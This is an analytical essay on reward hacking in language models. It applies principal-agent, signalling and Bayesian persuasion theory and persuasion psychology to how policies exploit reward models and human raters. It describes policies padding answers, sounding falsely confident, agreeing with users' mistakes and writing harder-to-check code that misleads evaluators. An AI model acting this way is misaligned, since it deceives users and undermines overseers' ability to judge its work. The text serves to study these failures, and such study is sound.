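Economists have long studied people who gain from looking better than they are, such as employees hoping for a promotion. Their theories predict what such people will do and how far they can mislead whoever judges them. Whether a prediction carries over to language models depends mostly on what the theory assumes about the judge.

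Some economic theories assume a scoring rule fixed in advance, such as a commission on every sale. These theories fit a fixed reward model. Others assume a person who knows that the other side wants a good verdict and interprets the evidence with that in mind. Human raters fit this second assumption only partly, because they need to know how the policy behaves to make the right allowances, and often they don't.

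### When the scoring rule stays the same

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Both sides can be right, because incentive pay affects both how hard people work and what they work on.

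In the paper's model, an *agent* divides effort among several tasks for a *principal*, who sees only noisy signals of the results and pays according to those signals. Let $t$ be the list of efforts, $\mu(t)$ the average signals they produce, $\alpha$ the pay for each signal and $C(t)$ the cost of the effort to the agent. Leaving risk aside, the agent chooses $t$ to maximize

$$\alpha^T \mu(t) - C(t)$$

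A worker earns nothing for a task that affects no signal. If all tasks draw on the same limited attention, a worker who is paid more for a measured task puts less effort into the unmeasured ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that incentives for one task should be weaker when the tasks that compete with it are harder to measure, and that sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage that doesn't depend on performance.

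This reasoning transfers well to reward models because the evaluator only has to apply a formula, and the agent doesn't have to understand it. A training algorithm that reinforces whatever scored well will shift effort as a calculating employee would. Risk aversion is important in many theories of pay and has no obvious counterpart in a policy, but Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their analysis doesn't depend on it. A developer's closest equivalent to a fixed wage is to optimize less, by using a larger KL penalty or stopping training earlier.

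A measure can also misdirect effort without leaving anything out. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a 1992 model by George Baker in which the agent misallocates effort across situations because the performance measure doesn't track the value of the work in each one. Suppose a warning about side effects improves the answers to 20% of medical questions by 5 points and makes the other 80% worse by 1 point. On average, a warning is worth 0.2 points. A reward model that has learned only this average will favor warnings everywhere, so the policy adds one to every answer. Adding them only where they help would be worth an average of 1 point per question instead of 0.2.

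In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) ask whether a designer can plan for this kind of gaming. Their example is a school that uses the number of books in a child's home to predict success. Once parents know the rule, they can buy an attic full of unread books. In the model, the school publishes its rule first and the parents respond. Admission is worth 2 points more to them than rejection, so they buy books whenever that costs less than 2 points.

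Suppose the school wants families with more than 100 books, and books are expensive enough that a family will buy extra ones to get in only if it needs fewer than 40. A bar of 100 would admit every family that started with more than 60 books, so the school can set the bar at 140, which admits only families that started with more than 100. A designer who knows the cost of gaming can therefore allow for it in advance. When Hardt and colleagues tried their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, it did better than a standard classifier, even when there was little gaming and they had only a rough estimate of its cost.

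The KL penalty works this way, since it reduces the policy's reward for moving towards answers that used to be improbable. But developers don't know in advance which feature the policy will exploit, so they don't know which threshold to raise. The school's problem is also simpler because unread books never make a child a better student. A longer answer may really be better, and a higher threshold for length would penalize answers that need the space.

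Keeping the rule secret doesn't help much either. Hardt and colleagues note that outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions, and a policy learns about a reward model the same way.

### A distortion index for reward models

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the theory of Holmstrom and Milgrom directly to language models. They describe an answer's quality as a list of $N$ dimensions, such as accuracy and tone, of which the evaluation covers only $K$. The policy divides a limited budget of effort among the dimensions, with diminishing returns in each. The developer gives dimension $i$ the weight $w_i$, the reward model gives it the weight $r_i$, and the policy behaves as if its own weights were

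$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers dimension } i \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The *alignment gap* $\lambda$ ranges from 0, where the policy would follow only the developer's goals, which it is supposed to have internalized, to 1, where it would follow only the evaluation. The *distortion index* of a dimension is the policy's weight divided by the developer's, $D_i = \tilde{w}_i / w_i$. Unmeasured dimensions always have the lowest index, $1 - \lambda$, so they get less effort than the developer wants. Wang and Huang call this inevitable for any finite evaluation.

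Here is an example with invented numbers. An answer can be accurate and it can be pleasant, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it. Extra effort on a dimension then yields $\tilde{w}_i / (2\sqrt{e_i})$, where $e_i$ is the effort already spent. The best split makes this yield equal for both dimensions, so effort is proportional to the square of the weight. With an alignment gap of 0.8, the policy divides its effort as follows:

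| | Accuracy | Pleasantness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's weight | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Reward model's weight | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Policy's weight | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Distortion index | 0.66 | 1.80 |
| Ideal share of effort | 84% | 16% |
| Actual share of effort | 42% | 58% |

Accuracy gets half the effort it should. Because of diminishing returns, accuracy falls by 29% rather than by half, and the extra pleasantness makes up for some of the loss. By the developer's weights, the answers are worth about 10% less than they could be.

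The index ranks dimensions by how far they depart from their ideal share of effort, not by how much effort they get. Wang and Huang mistakenly claim that, of two dimensions with the same returns to effort, the one with the higher index gets more effort. If the alignment gap in the example falls to 0.5, pleasantness has an index of 1.50 and accuracy only 0.79, but accuracy still gets 60% of the effort.

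They are also wrong that a measured dimension gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1. Multiplying both reward weights in the original example by ten raises the indices to 4.8 and 16.2, but the policy can't spend too much on both out of a fixed budget, and accuracy gets only 32% of it. Reward scores share no natural unit with the developer's values, so an index is meaningful only in comparison with the others. Both mistakes can be corrected, and comparing the indices still shows which qualities a policy is likely to overdo or neglect.

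The claim of inevitability has a deeper problem, because it depends on an axiom that some examples violate. Wang and Huang say their axioms are so modest that no alignment researcher should find them deniable, and hardly anyone will deny that quality has several dimensions or that effort is limited. But they also require the evaluation to cover fewer dimensions than quality has. The example above violates this axiom, because quality there has two dimensions, accuracy and pleasantness, and the reward model responds to both. The paper's own example of sycophancy, which uses accuracy and user satisfaction, violates it too. In both examples, the distortion comes from wrong weights rather than missing coverage.

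Wang and Huang defend the axiom by counting any single score as one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator. This conflicts with their own formula, which gives a single reward model a separate weight for each dimension. By the same reasoning, the developer's objective in their model would also count as one dimension, since it is a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities. Yet a reward model that computed this sum exactly would produce the ideal split of effort. The split depends on which qualities affect the score and by how much. Real reward models may well ignore some qualities entirely, but whether they do has to be measured.

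Besides the axioms, the proof relies on the formula for the policy's weights, which already assumes that unmeasured qualities lose weight. It also assumes that any part of the policy that doesn't come from the evaluation faithfully copies the developer's goals, which rules out habits from pretraining.

That assumption causes trouble when Wang and Huang turn to agents with many tools. They argue that every pair of tools can interact, so the number of things to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, while the budget for checking grows more slowly. The covered share therefore shrinks towards zero, and they conclude that the damage grows without limit. Suppose every pair interacts, the developer can afford five checks per tool, and all dimensions matter equally. With square-root returns, correct weights on everything measured and an alignment gap of 0.8, their model gives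 these losses:

| Tools | Quality dimensions | Dimensions measured | Loss of achievable quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 3% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 500 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 5,000 | 7% |

As tools are added, the damage rises and then falls. With 1,000 tools, the evaluation doesn't measure 99% of the dimensions, and the policy divides its effort among those just as the developer would. This isn't reassuring, because it follows from the assumption that the policy's goals match the developer's wherever it isn't measured. But it does mean that the conclusion about unlimited damage doesn't follow from the model. The claim that the work of checking every interaction grows quickly is better supported, although one test of the final result can sometimes cover many interactions.

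Some failures don't fit the economic model. Wang and Huang use it to explain padding, but it assumes that every dimension has positive value to the developer, and extra length often has no value or negative value. In this model, a higher score always comes from more of some real quality, so it can explain an assistant that is too pleasant and not accurate enough, but not the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers.

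The index also omits the raters' weights. It compares the reward model's weights directly with the developer's, so it combines reward-model error and rater error in one number. Wang and Huang suggest estimating the developer's weights from experts or from user studies. If users in such a study weigh pleasantness at 0.6, as the reward model does, both indices equal 1 and don't show the rater error they should.

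### Does it matter that a policy chooses nothing?

A policy doesn't weigh effort against payoff, so one could object to applying economics to it. Wang and Huang answer with a standard defense in economics, which goes back to Milton Friedman, that a theory may describe people *as if* they maximized something, provided its predictions are accurate. This is a fair answer for the basic prediction, because training moves the policy towards higher scores, and its behavior can come to resemble the choices of someone who wants high scores.

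The defense depends on how accurate the predictions are, though, and Wang and Huang leave the experiments to future work. They propose using the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference to test whether a model divides its tokens consistently as budgets and prices change. A model that passed would be acting as if it had some stable objective, but that objective might be very different from the one in their formula.

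Their method of measuring the alignment gap, which compares a model's behavior with and without evaluation, is more doubtful. The comparison makes sense for an employee who slows down when nobody is measuring output. But a policy that has learned to write long answers will write them whether or not anything scores them, so the measured gap would be close to zero even if training had badly distorted the policy. The comparison could detect only a policy that recognizes evaluations and behaves differently during them.

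*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes a distortion index credited to Wang and Huang, but it computes a different quantity from theirs. The user lists the qualities that matter and tags each test with the qualities it covers. A quality with no tests gets an index of 1 and the best-covered quality gets 0, so high values signal neglect, whereas in the original theory low values do. The index is useful for spotting missing tests, such as one for honesty, but it can't confirm the theory because it uses neither the reward model's weights nor the policy's behavior.

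### When the evaluator discounts what she sees

A person who reads a glowing job application usually assumes that the applicant has polished it. Economists have several theories about evaluators who adjust for this.

Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, argued that employees will waste time trying to sway managers who have discretion over decisions that affect them, and that organizations should therefore limit that discretion. Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, gives the example of promotion by seniority, which may promote the wrong person but leaves little to gain from "buttering up the boss".

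Powell also works out what happens when the decision maker sees the influence coming. In a simplified version, let $s$ be an answer's true quality, which averages zero, $m$ the amount by which the agent inflates its appearance, and $\varepsilon$ random noise. The evaluator sees only the sum of the three. She expects some inflation $\hat{m}$ and subtracts it. Because the signal is noisy, she moves only part of the way towards what remains:

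$$\text{estimate} = \varphi\,(s + m + \varepsilon - \hat{m})$$

The factor $\varphi$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the signal is more reliable. One more unit of inflation raises the estimate by $\varphi$, whatever the evaluator expects. If the agent maximizes the estimate minus a penalty of $m^2/2$ for inflation $m$, it chooses $m = \varphi$.

With $\varphi = 0.8$, the agent inflates by 0.8, and an evaluator who knows this subtracts 0.8 and is right on average. Nobody gains from this *signal jamming*, but the agent can't stop, because an uninflated answer would get the same discount and look 0.64 points worse than it is. Similarly, raters who have learned to expect polish underrate an honest, plainly written answer, much as Lang and colleagues' suspicious rater penalized a short log.

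A fixed reward model trained on uninflated answers corresponds to $\hat{m} = 0$. In the example, it overestimates the inflated answer by 0.64 points, and it will keep doing so no matter how many such answers it scores. Retraining it on fresh labels works like a delayed discount, provided the raters have noticed the inflation.

Developers can apply Milgrom's remedy by limiting their raters' discretion with a strict checklist, which makes the raters harder to persuade. But a checklist is a fixed scoring rule, so the policy will then neglect whatever isn't on it, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe.

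### Agreement and empty assurances

Prendergast (1993) showed in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* that workers have a reason to conform to a supervisor's opinion whenever the supervisor has to judge their work subjectively, even if the supervisor isn't vain. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a boss who wants to know some number, has a rough estimate of her own and pays an employee to find a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can reward the employee only for coming close to her estimate. An employee who knew that estimate exactly would repeat it and skip the research.

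The boss in Prendergast's account is rational and wants the truth. Workers still earn more by agreeing with her, because her own opinion is the best check she has on their answers. He adds that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest.

For this to happen, the agent needs a clue to the evaluator's opinion. Annotators seldom provide one, but a user who writes "I'm pretty sure this clause is void, right?" does. A reward model can also learn to favor agreement if its training data include many such prompts and the raters preferred answers that agreed with the user.

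Users, unlike annotators, can also ignore all the advice they get. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who shares the listener's preferences among several projects but doesn't count what the listener gains by rejecting them all. If rejecting them all is moderately attractive, the adviser leans towards projects that look better, even when both sides would be better off with a different one. A chatbot might similarly suggest the repair that sounds most plausible instead of the one most likely to work, because the latter sounds odd and the user would close the window. This pressure is weaker when an annotator must pick one of two answers.

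*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a better-informed sender will reveal to a receiver with somewhat different interests when the sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver can't check it. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Suppose an answer's quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the sender always wants the receiver to think it is 0.1 better than it is. In the standard version of the model, the sender can convey at most whether quality is below or above 0.3, and the receiver then estimates 0.15 or 0.65. The cutoff is 0.3 because a sender whose answer has that quality wants an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between the two estimates, and so has no preference between the messages. If the sender wants an estimate at least 0.25 too high, the messages convey nothing about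 quality.

A policy that is rewarded for approval whether or not its answers are right has an even greater conflict of interest. If the phrase "I am certain" raised approval, training would add it to every answer, and it would no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones. A human rater who knew this would ignore the phrase, but a fixed reward model that had learned to score it highly would continue to do so.

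Not everything in an answer is cheap talk of this sort. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with theories in which people can withhold information but can't lie. A quotation from a contract that the tenant has on the desk comes close to what those theories describe, since a false quotation would be easy to spot. A quoted statute can be verified in principle, but for a rater with three minutes it may be little better than an assurance.

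### The 60% ceiling

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that a policy can win approval its answers don't deserve, up to a limit, even from a perfectly rational rater who knows exactly how the policy behaves.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants to convict as many defendants as possible. Only 30% are guilty, and the judge convicts when she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor chooses the investigation but must report its result truthfully. A complete investigation leads to convictions in 30% of cases. The best one for the prosecutor incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent, which is 60% of defendants. Half of those defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, even though she knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

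The same numbers can describe a rater who sees 100 answers, 30 of them correct, and approves any answer she thinks is at least 50% likely to be correct. If the policy makes 30 of the 70 wrong answers look just as good as the 30 correct ones, she approves all 60, and half of those are wrong. Her verdicts are right 70% of the time, the same as if she had rejected everything.

No disclosure strategy can win more than 60% approval. A rational rater's beliefs may be too high for one answer and too low for another, but they must average out to the true share of correct answers. If $c$ is that share and $p$ is the belief she needs before she approves, then

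$$\text{approval} \times p \le c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{approval} \le \frac{c}{p} = \frac{0.3}{0.5} = 60\%$$

The policy can't exceed this limit by lying, as long as the rater knows how often answers that look like this one are correct. The limit doesn't depend on Kamenica and Gentzkow's assumption that the sender can't distort the result of the investigation. That assumption helps the prosecutor reach 60%, because it lets the judge trust the report. The policy can raise the limit by becoming more accurate. If 40% of its answers were correct, it could win up to 80% approval.

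A fixed reward model has no such limit on how many answers can score highly. If it gives polished answers high scores, all 100 answers can be polished and score highly even though only 30 are correct. The average score doesn't have to match the share of correct answers, because the reward model doesn't give polish less weight when polish becomes common.

People can behave in the same way. In a later review, Kamenica (2019) describes the theory as one about decision makers who understand how the information they see is produced. A rater often lacks this understanding because the policy has changed since she last learned about it. Suppose that before training, 27 of the 30 correct answers and 7 of the 70 wrong ones looked polished. Polish was then a good sign, since 79% of polished answers were correct, and the rater approved all 34 of them. Training might now teach the policy to polish every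 answer, or to polish only as many wrong answers as a well-informed rater would tolerate.

| What the policy polishes | Approved by a rater who knows | Approved by a rater who doesn't | Approved by a fixed reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: 27 correct, 7 wrong | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| All 30 correct, 30 wrong | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| All 30 correct, all 70 wrong | 0 | 100 | 100 |

For the reward model, "approved" means a score above the level that matched approval before training. The unaware rater and the reward model behave identically because both apply a rule that was accurate for the old policy. The aware rater rejects everything in the last row because polish is no longer evidence of correctness and only 30% of the answers are correct.

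To become aware, a rater has to find out how her earlier verdicts turned out. A paid annotator may never hear about an answer again. The tenant may learn that the statute is fake when the landlord's lawyer looks it up, but a user who never runs into the consequences learns as little as the annotator. Some raters may be suspicious by temperament, but that doesn't ensure that they discount by the right amount.

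In one setting of Wen and colleagues' experiment, human evaluators' verdicts on the trained policy's answers were wrong 58.5% of the time. A rational evaluator with correct beliefs about the policy can't be wrong more than half the time in the long run, because she always picks the likelier verdict. Unless the figure is a sampling accident, the evaluators trusted signs that had stopped being reliable. They didn't know whether training had changed the policy, and they behaved much more like the fixed rule than like the rational evaluator.

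### Simple selection or planning ahead

Most of these predictions concern a gain from a single answer, so training can produce them simply by reinforcing whatever scored well.

Predictions about reputation don't apply to a policy that receives a separate score for each answer, unless it plans beyond the current answer or its training rewards whole conversations. Bengt Holmstrom's theory of career concerns, where signal jamming originated, deals with managers who work hard today to influence what the market will think of their ability later. (Heinsalu's *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (2018) corrected some mathematical errors in the theory and found the results qualitatively unchanged.) A policy scored one answer at a time gains nothing by being scrupulous now in order to exploit the trust later. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, whose reward covered the entire game, did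 learn to repay investors generously at first and poorly later.

Wang and Huang conjecture that once an agent's capability passes some threshold, it stops taking the evaluation as given and spends part of its effort on making its work harder to evaluate. They say they haven't proved this. Experiments so far suggest that the threshold isn't high, since Wen and colleagues' policy had only 7 billion parameters and already wrote programs that were harder to read.

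The table applies each prediction to a fixed reward model, a paid annotator and a user. "Selection" means training can produce the behavior without any planning by the policy.

| Prediction | What the evaluator must do | What the agent needs | Fixed reward model | Annotator | User | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort moves to measured qualities (Holmstrom and Milgrom) | Reward some qualities and miss others | Selection | Yes | Yes, for whatever they can't check | Yes, for whatever they can't check | Padding and lists fit loosely; Wang and Huang leave tests of their index to future work |
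| A measure that is right on average misdirects effort (Baker) | Ignore differences between situations | Selection | Yes, where it misses context | Less, if they read the prompt closely | Less, since they know what they need | The spread of lists is consistent with it, but no direct test |
| A designer can allow for gaming in advance (Hardt and colleagues) | Commit to a rule and know what gaming costs | Selection, with many scored attempts | Partly, as the exploits are unknown | Only with strict criteria | No | Hardt and colleagues tested it on spam, not on chatbots |
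| The evaluator discounts expected influence (Powell) | Know roughly how much to expect | Selection | No, until retraining | Only if they know the policy's habits | Possibly, after long use | Indirect evidence against: people barely noticed false claims in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues |
| The agent repeats the evaluator's opinion (Prendergast) | Judge by her own opinion for lack of anything better | Selection and a clue to the opinion | Yes, if its data rewarded agreement | Rarely, as the prompt seldom reveals their view | Yes | Supported with simulated users by Williams and colleagues |
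| Unverifiable assurances lose their meaning (Sobel and Crawford) | Know what the agent wants | Selection, if assurances raise approval | No, it can go on rewarding them | Only if wary | Only if wary | Theory only in Sobel and Crawford |
| Approval can't exceed $c/p$ (Kamenica and Gentzkow) | Know how the current policy's answers relate to the truth | Nothing for the limit; a finely tuned mix to reach it | No | Only if they know the current policy | Only if they learn how answers turn out | Indirect: Wen and colleagues' evaluators did worse than the theory allows |
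| The agent behaves well now to gain trust for later (Holmstrom) | Remember earlier behavior | Planning ahead, or rewards for long interactions | No, if it scores answers separately | Hardly | Yes, over a long relationship | Indirect: Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did this in a simple game, without language |

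## Which findings from psychology apply to each?

Economic theories predict when an agent can gain by misleading an evaluator, but not which features of an answer will mislead. Psychologists have studied that question in people for decades, mostly with speeches and advertisements. A policy trained on human verdicts could learn to use any feature that sways them, including those psychologists have identified. Some of the findings also apply to reward models, because they learn from people's choices. The rest depend on human traits that reward models lack, such as limited patience or a liking for people who agree with you.

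### Hurry and surface cues

The best-known theory of persuasion is Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's *elaboration likelihood model*. "Elaboration" means how much someone thinks about the arguments in a message. People who are motivated and able to think about the arguments take the *central route* and go by their quality. People who lack the motivation or the ability take the *peripheral route* and go by cues such as the speaker's title.

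Simply Psychology's overview *Elaboration Likelihood Model* describes a 1981 experiment in which 145 students heard a speech in favor of compulsory final exams. Some heard strong arguments and others weak ones, and they were told that the speaker was either a Princeton professor or a high-school student. Students who expected the exams to start the next year judged the proposal by the arguments and ignored the speaker's expertise. Those who expected them in ten years judged it by the speaker and largely ignored the arguments.

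In another experiment, uninvolved people found a message more convincing when it contained more arguments, almost regardless of their quality. Macmillan's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, part of a psychology textbook, mentions a similar rule of thumb, that someone who speaks for a long time must have a valid point. Both tendencies would make a long answer with many bullet points more persuasive.

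A paid annotator has little reason to care about a stranger's lease. The tenant cares a great deal but may not know enough law to judge the explanation. Since the central route requires both motivation and ability, either person may rely instead on how official the citation looks.

Time pressure affects good and bad answers differently. People partly persuade themselves through their own thoughts about a message, and distraction interrupts those thoughts. It usually reduces support for a strong argument, but it can increase support for a weak one because people don't think of the objections. In the earlier example, raters approved 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Suppose hurry changes these figures to 70% and 50%. If half the answers are correct, overall approval is 60% either way, so the developers wouldn't notice the change from that figure. But the gain in approval from replacing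 a wrong answer with a correct one drops from 40 percentage points to 20.

According to the elaboration likelihood model, opinions formed by the peripheral route soon fade. This fading doesn't help in training, because the rater's verdict goes into the dataset straight away. A reward model trained on that verdict may preserve an impression the rater no longer has.

The theory's main prediction has held up fairly well. Simply Psychology reports that Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis pooled 134 effects and found that the quality of arguments matters more when people think harder. Whether people have two separate routes is less clear. Kruglanski and Thompson objected that the arguments in the early experiments were long and complicated while the cues were short and simple, so people may use whatever evidence they have the energy to process. Both views predict that raters will give evidence less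 weight when it is tedious to check.

*Comparing predictions from the Elaboration Likelihood Model and a Bayesian model* reports a result less favorable to the first model. How much a person elaborated did not change the influence of argument quality or source reliability. However, participants judged how strongly a fictitious character would believe something, so the experiment mainly tested their ideas about persuasion.

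Critics also fault the classic experiments for using captive students who read one short message on a topic they didn't care about. This is a serious weakness in a theory of political campaigns, but annotators work under similar conditions, so the criticism matters less for human raters.

Persuasion effects are usually small, but optimizing against a reward model can greatly amplify them. Weber and Popova, who collected 206 effects from meta-analyses in 2012, found a median correlation of 0.11. Very roughly, an answer containing a cue with an effect of that size would win 55% of comparisons with an otherwise equal answer. A reward model that learned this preference exactly would score the answer with the cue 0.2 points higher, since $\log(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. With $\beta = 0.05$, fully optimizing against that reward model would multiply the odds of giving the answer with the cue by $e^4$,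 or about 55.

### Confident answers

People tend to treat a confident tone and easy-to-read text as signs of truth. For example, jurors who can't follow a technical witness may judge the witness by credentials or confidence instead.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether confidence has this effect on people who check language models' answers. The researchers gave models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, and in simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates, though they concede that their ratings were not strictly unbiased.

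The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, but the researchers counted fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality (0.68). This correlation is much larger than the typical persuasion effect, but it doesn't measure persuasion, because good answers may sound more assertive. The comparison of error counts is better evidence, since it shows people judging the same property differently depending on tone.

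The results for complex language don't fit the idea that people trust text more when it is easy to read. Crowdworkers rated complex answers slightly higher for quality, perhaps because technical terms suggest expertise. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the complex answers, but the crowdworkers didn't.

Asking raters a separate question about accuracy doesn't fully isolate accuracy from such biases, because raters who dislike an answer for one reason seem to find other faults with it. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group mark ten types of error and another rate overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. They also included answers that belonged to a different prompt. The crowdworkers marked these down for factual errors as well as for irrelevance, even though they had been told to judge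 facts regardless of the prompt.

Hosking and colleagues also found what they call preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with a large amount of such feedback, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality rating, but the models differed in many other ways.

### Agreement and flattery

Psychologists use the term *ingratiation* for flattering people or agreeing with them to win their favor. Under Friestad and Wright's *persuasion knowledge model* (1994), people discount what they recognize as an attempt to sway them. Together, these ideas suggest that a policy trained on human judgments would learn to agree with people without effusive praise. Discounting protects people only when they notice the tactic, and in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, they barely noticed false claims.

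In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature changed the chance that raters preferred an answer. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also raised the chance, but no single feature changed it by more than about 6 percentage points.

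The team also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Crowdworkers without internet access compared a convincing answer that agreed with the user to one that corrected the mistake and explained why, with five people judging each pair. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

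The answers didn't flatter these crowdworkers, because the misconception belonged to someone else. The experiment therefore measures how well people can resist a good argument for a false claim, and provides little evidence about how much they enjoy being told they are right. Users judging answers to their own questions may be more susceptible.

More recent work suggests that raters' taste for agreement varies widely. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance. They used an AI judge to grade how much each answer in three public datasets agreed with the user. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer agreed more with the user than the rejected one, minus the share in which it agreed less.

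| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Crowdworkers imagining they had written the request | Users of a public website | Annotators in five countries |
| All comparisons | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low-stakes claims | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
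| High-stakes claims | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. Both findings count against the simple explanation that annotators like flattery and models learn it from them. The general preference that Sharma and colleagues found for answers that match the user's beliefs may also partly reflect users whose beliefs were correct.

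The exception is Chatbot Arena, where users chose the more agreeable answer much more often even when their moral claims were invalid. The preference also grew when more was at stake, although the elaboration likelihood model would lead one to expect closer scrutiny. One possible reason is that these users were judging answers to their own questions. Petty and Cacioppo allow for people who think hard but in the direction of the conclusion they want. The crowdworkers, who only imagined having asked, had less to defend. That would fit the theory of ingratiation as well, but the datasets also differ in their questions and answers, so the comparison can't settle the matter. (It is also the kind of after-the-fact explanation that critics of Petty and Cacioppo complain about.)

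A reward model may also pick up a bias from raters who make no mistakes, as in the experiments of Hahm and colleagues. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that training on a dataset full of valid claims can create a broad association between agreement and reward.

### What a reward model takes over from people

Both people and the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues were less likely to choose an improved summary when it was shorter, but the effect was much stronger for the reward model. Across all the improved summaries, the reward model chose the improvement 82.8% of the time and people chose it 84.1% of the time. When the improved summary was shorter, those rates were 62.6% and 76.4%, which is 20.2 points lower for the reward model and 7.7 points lower for people. People may have had a good reason to hesitate, since shortening a summary can remove something useful.

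The reward model didn't produce this result by judging only length, since it scored an original summary higher than a version with the participants' roles swapped 97.2% of the time. A reward model can detect who did what to whom and still have a crude bias toward longer text.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* suggests how such exaggeration arises. The study's reward models were trained on a dataset in which raters chose the answer with a list or similar structure 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers had it. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. To separate these features from other merits, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. People, reward models and AI judges then chose between the two versions.

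Averaged over length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, the presence of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's (+0.36). A likely explanation is that jargon in ordinary answers often comes with real expertise, so when raters reward the expertise, a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward the jargon.

People's preferences predict a reward model's preferences better for some features than for others. The reward models conflicted with the human majority on about 15% of pairs that differed in structure, but on more than half of those that differed in jargon or vagueness, which is more often than a coin flip would. The reward models scored the flattering version higher about as often as people chose it, yet they still disagreed with people on roughly 40% of those pairs. Similar overall rates are weak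 evidence that a reward model has learned to reproduce people's reactions to flattery.

Sharma and colleagues' study of misconceptions also allows a comparison between reward models and people. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a convincing answer that agreed with the user over a bare correction 95% of the time. This may partly have been a preference for detail, because the bare correction explained nothing. The model usually preferred a correction that came with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the agreeing answer 45% of the time. People also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. However, the researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts using another reward model, so the test was probably harder for reward models than for people.

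A reward model that prefers sycophantic answers doesn't always make a policy more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2's feedback became more biased towards what users liked, and it repeated users' mistakes more often. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from a different policy, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. The reward model also rewarded truthfulness, and the outcome depended on which answers it had to choose from. The earlier calculation, in which a small preference multiplied the odds by 55, assumed that the answers didn't differ in any other way.

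Other findings about people don't apply to a fixed reward model. It doesn't tire, although the effects of tired raters remain in its training data. As the economic theories implied, it also doesn't grow suspicious of praise that appears in every answer. It doesn't return favors either, so praise raises the score it gives only if something in its training has linked praise to good answers.

Psychology also can't predict many of a reward model's mistakes. No theory of persuasion would predict that gibberish could outscore GPT-5's answers. Even mistakes that look human vary unpredictably from one reward model to the next. For instance, Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that removing caveats should make an answer more convincing. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the reward model that did worst on missing caveats preferred the sound answer in only 21% of those pairs, but in 99% of pairs from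 another group of sycophantic answers. A smaller reward model preferred the sound answer in 74% and 64% of pairs, respectively. All the flawed answers were about as long as the sound ones, so length can't explain these differences. A developer can use psychology to decide what to test, but has to run the tests on each reward model.

### AI judges

An AI judge is somewhere between a learned reward model and a human rater. It doesn't tire as an annotator does, but developers can instruct it in words and ask it to assess an argument. It has also learned from a great deal of human writing, including examples of people flattering one another.

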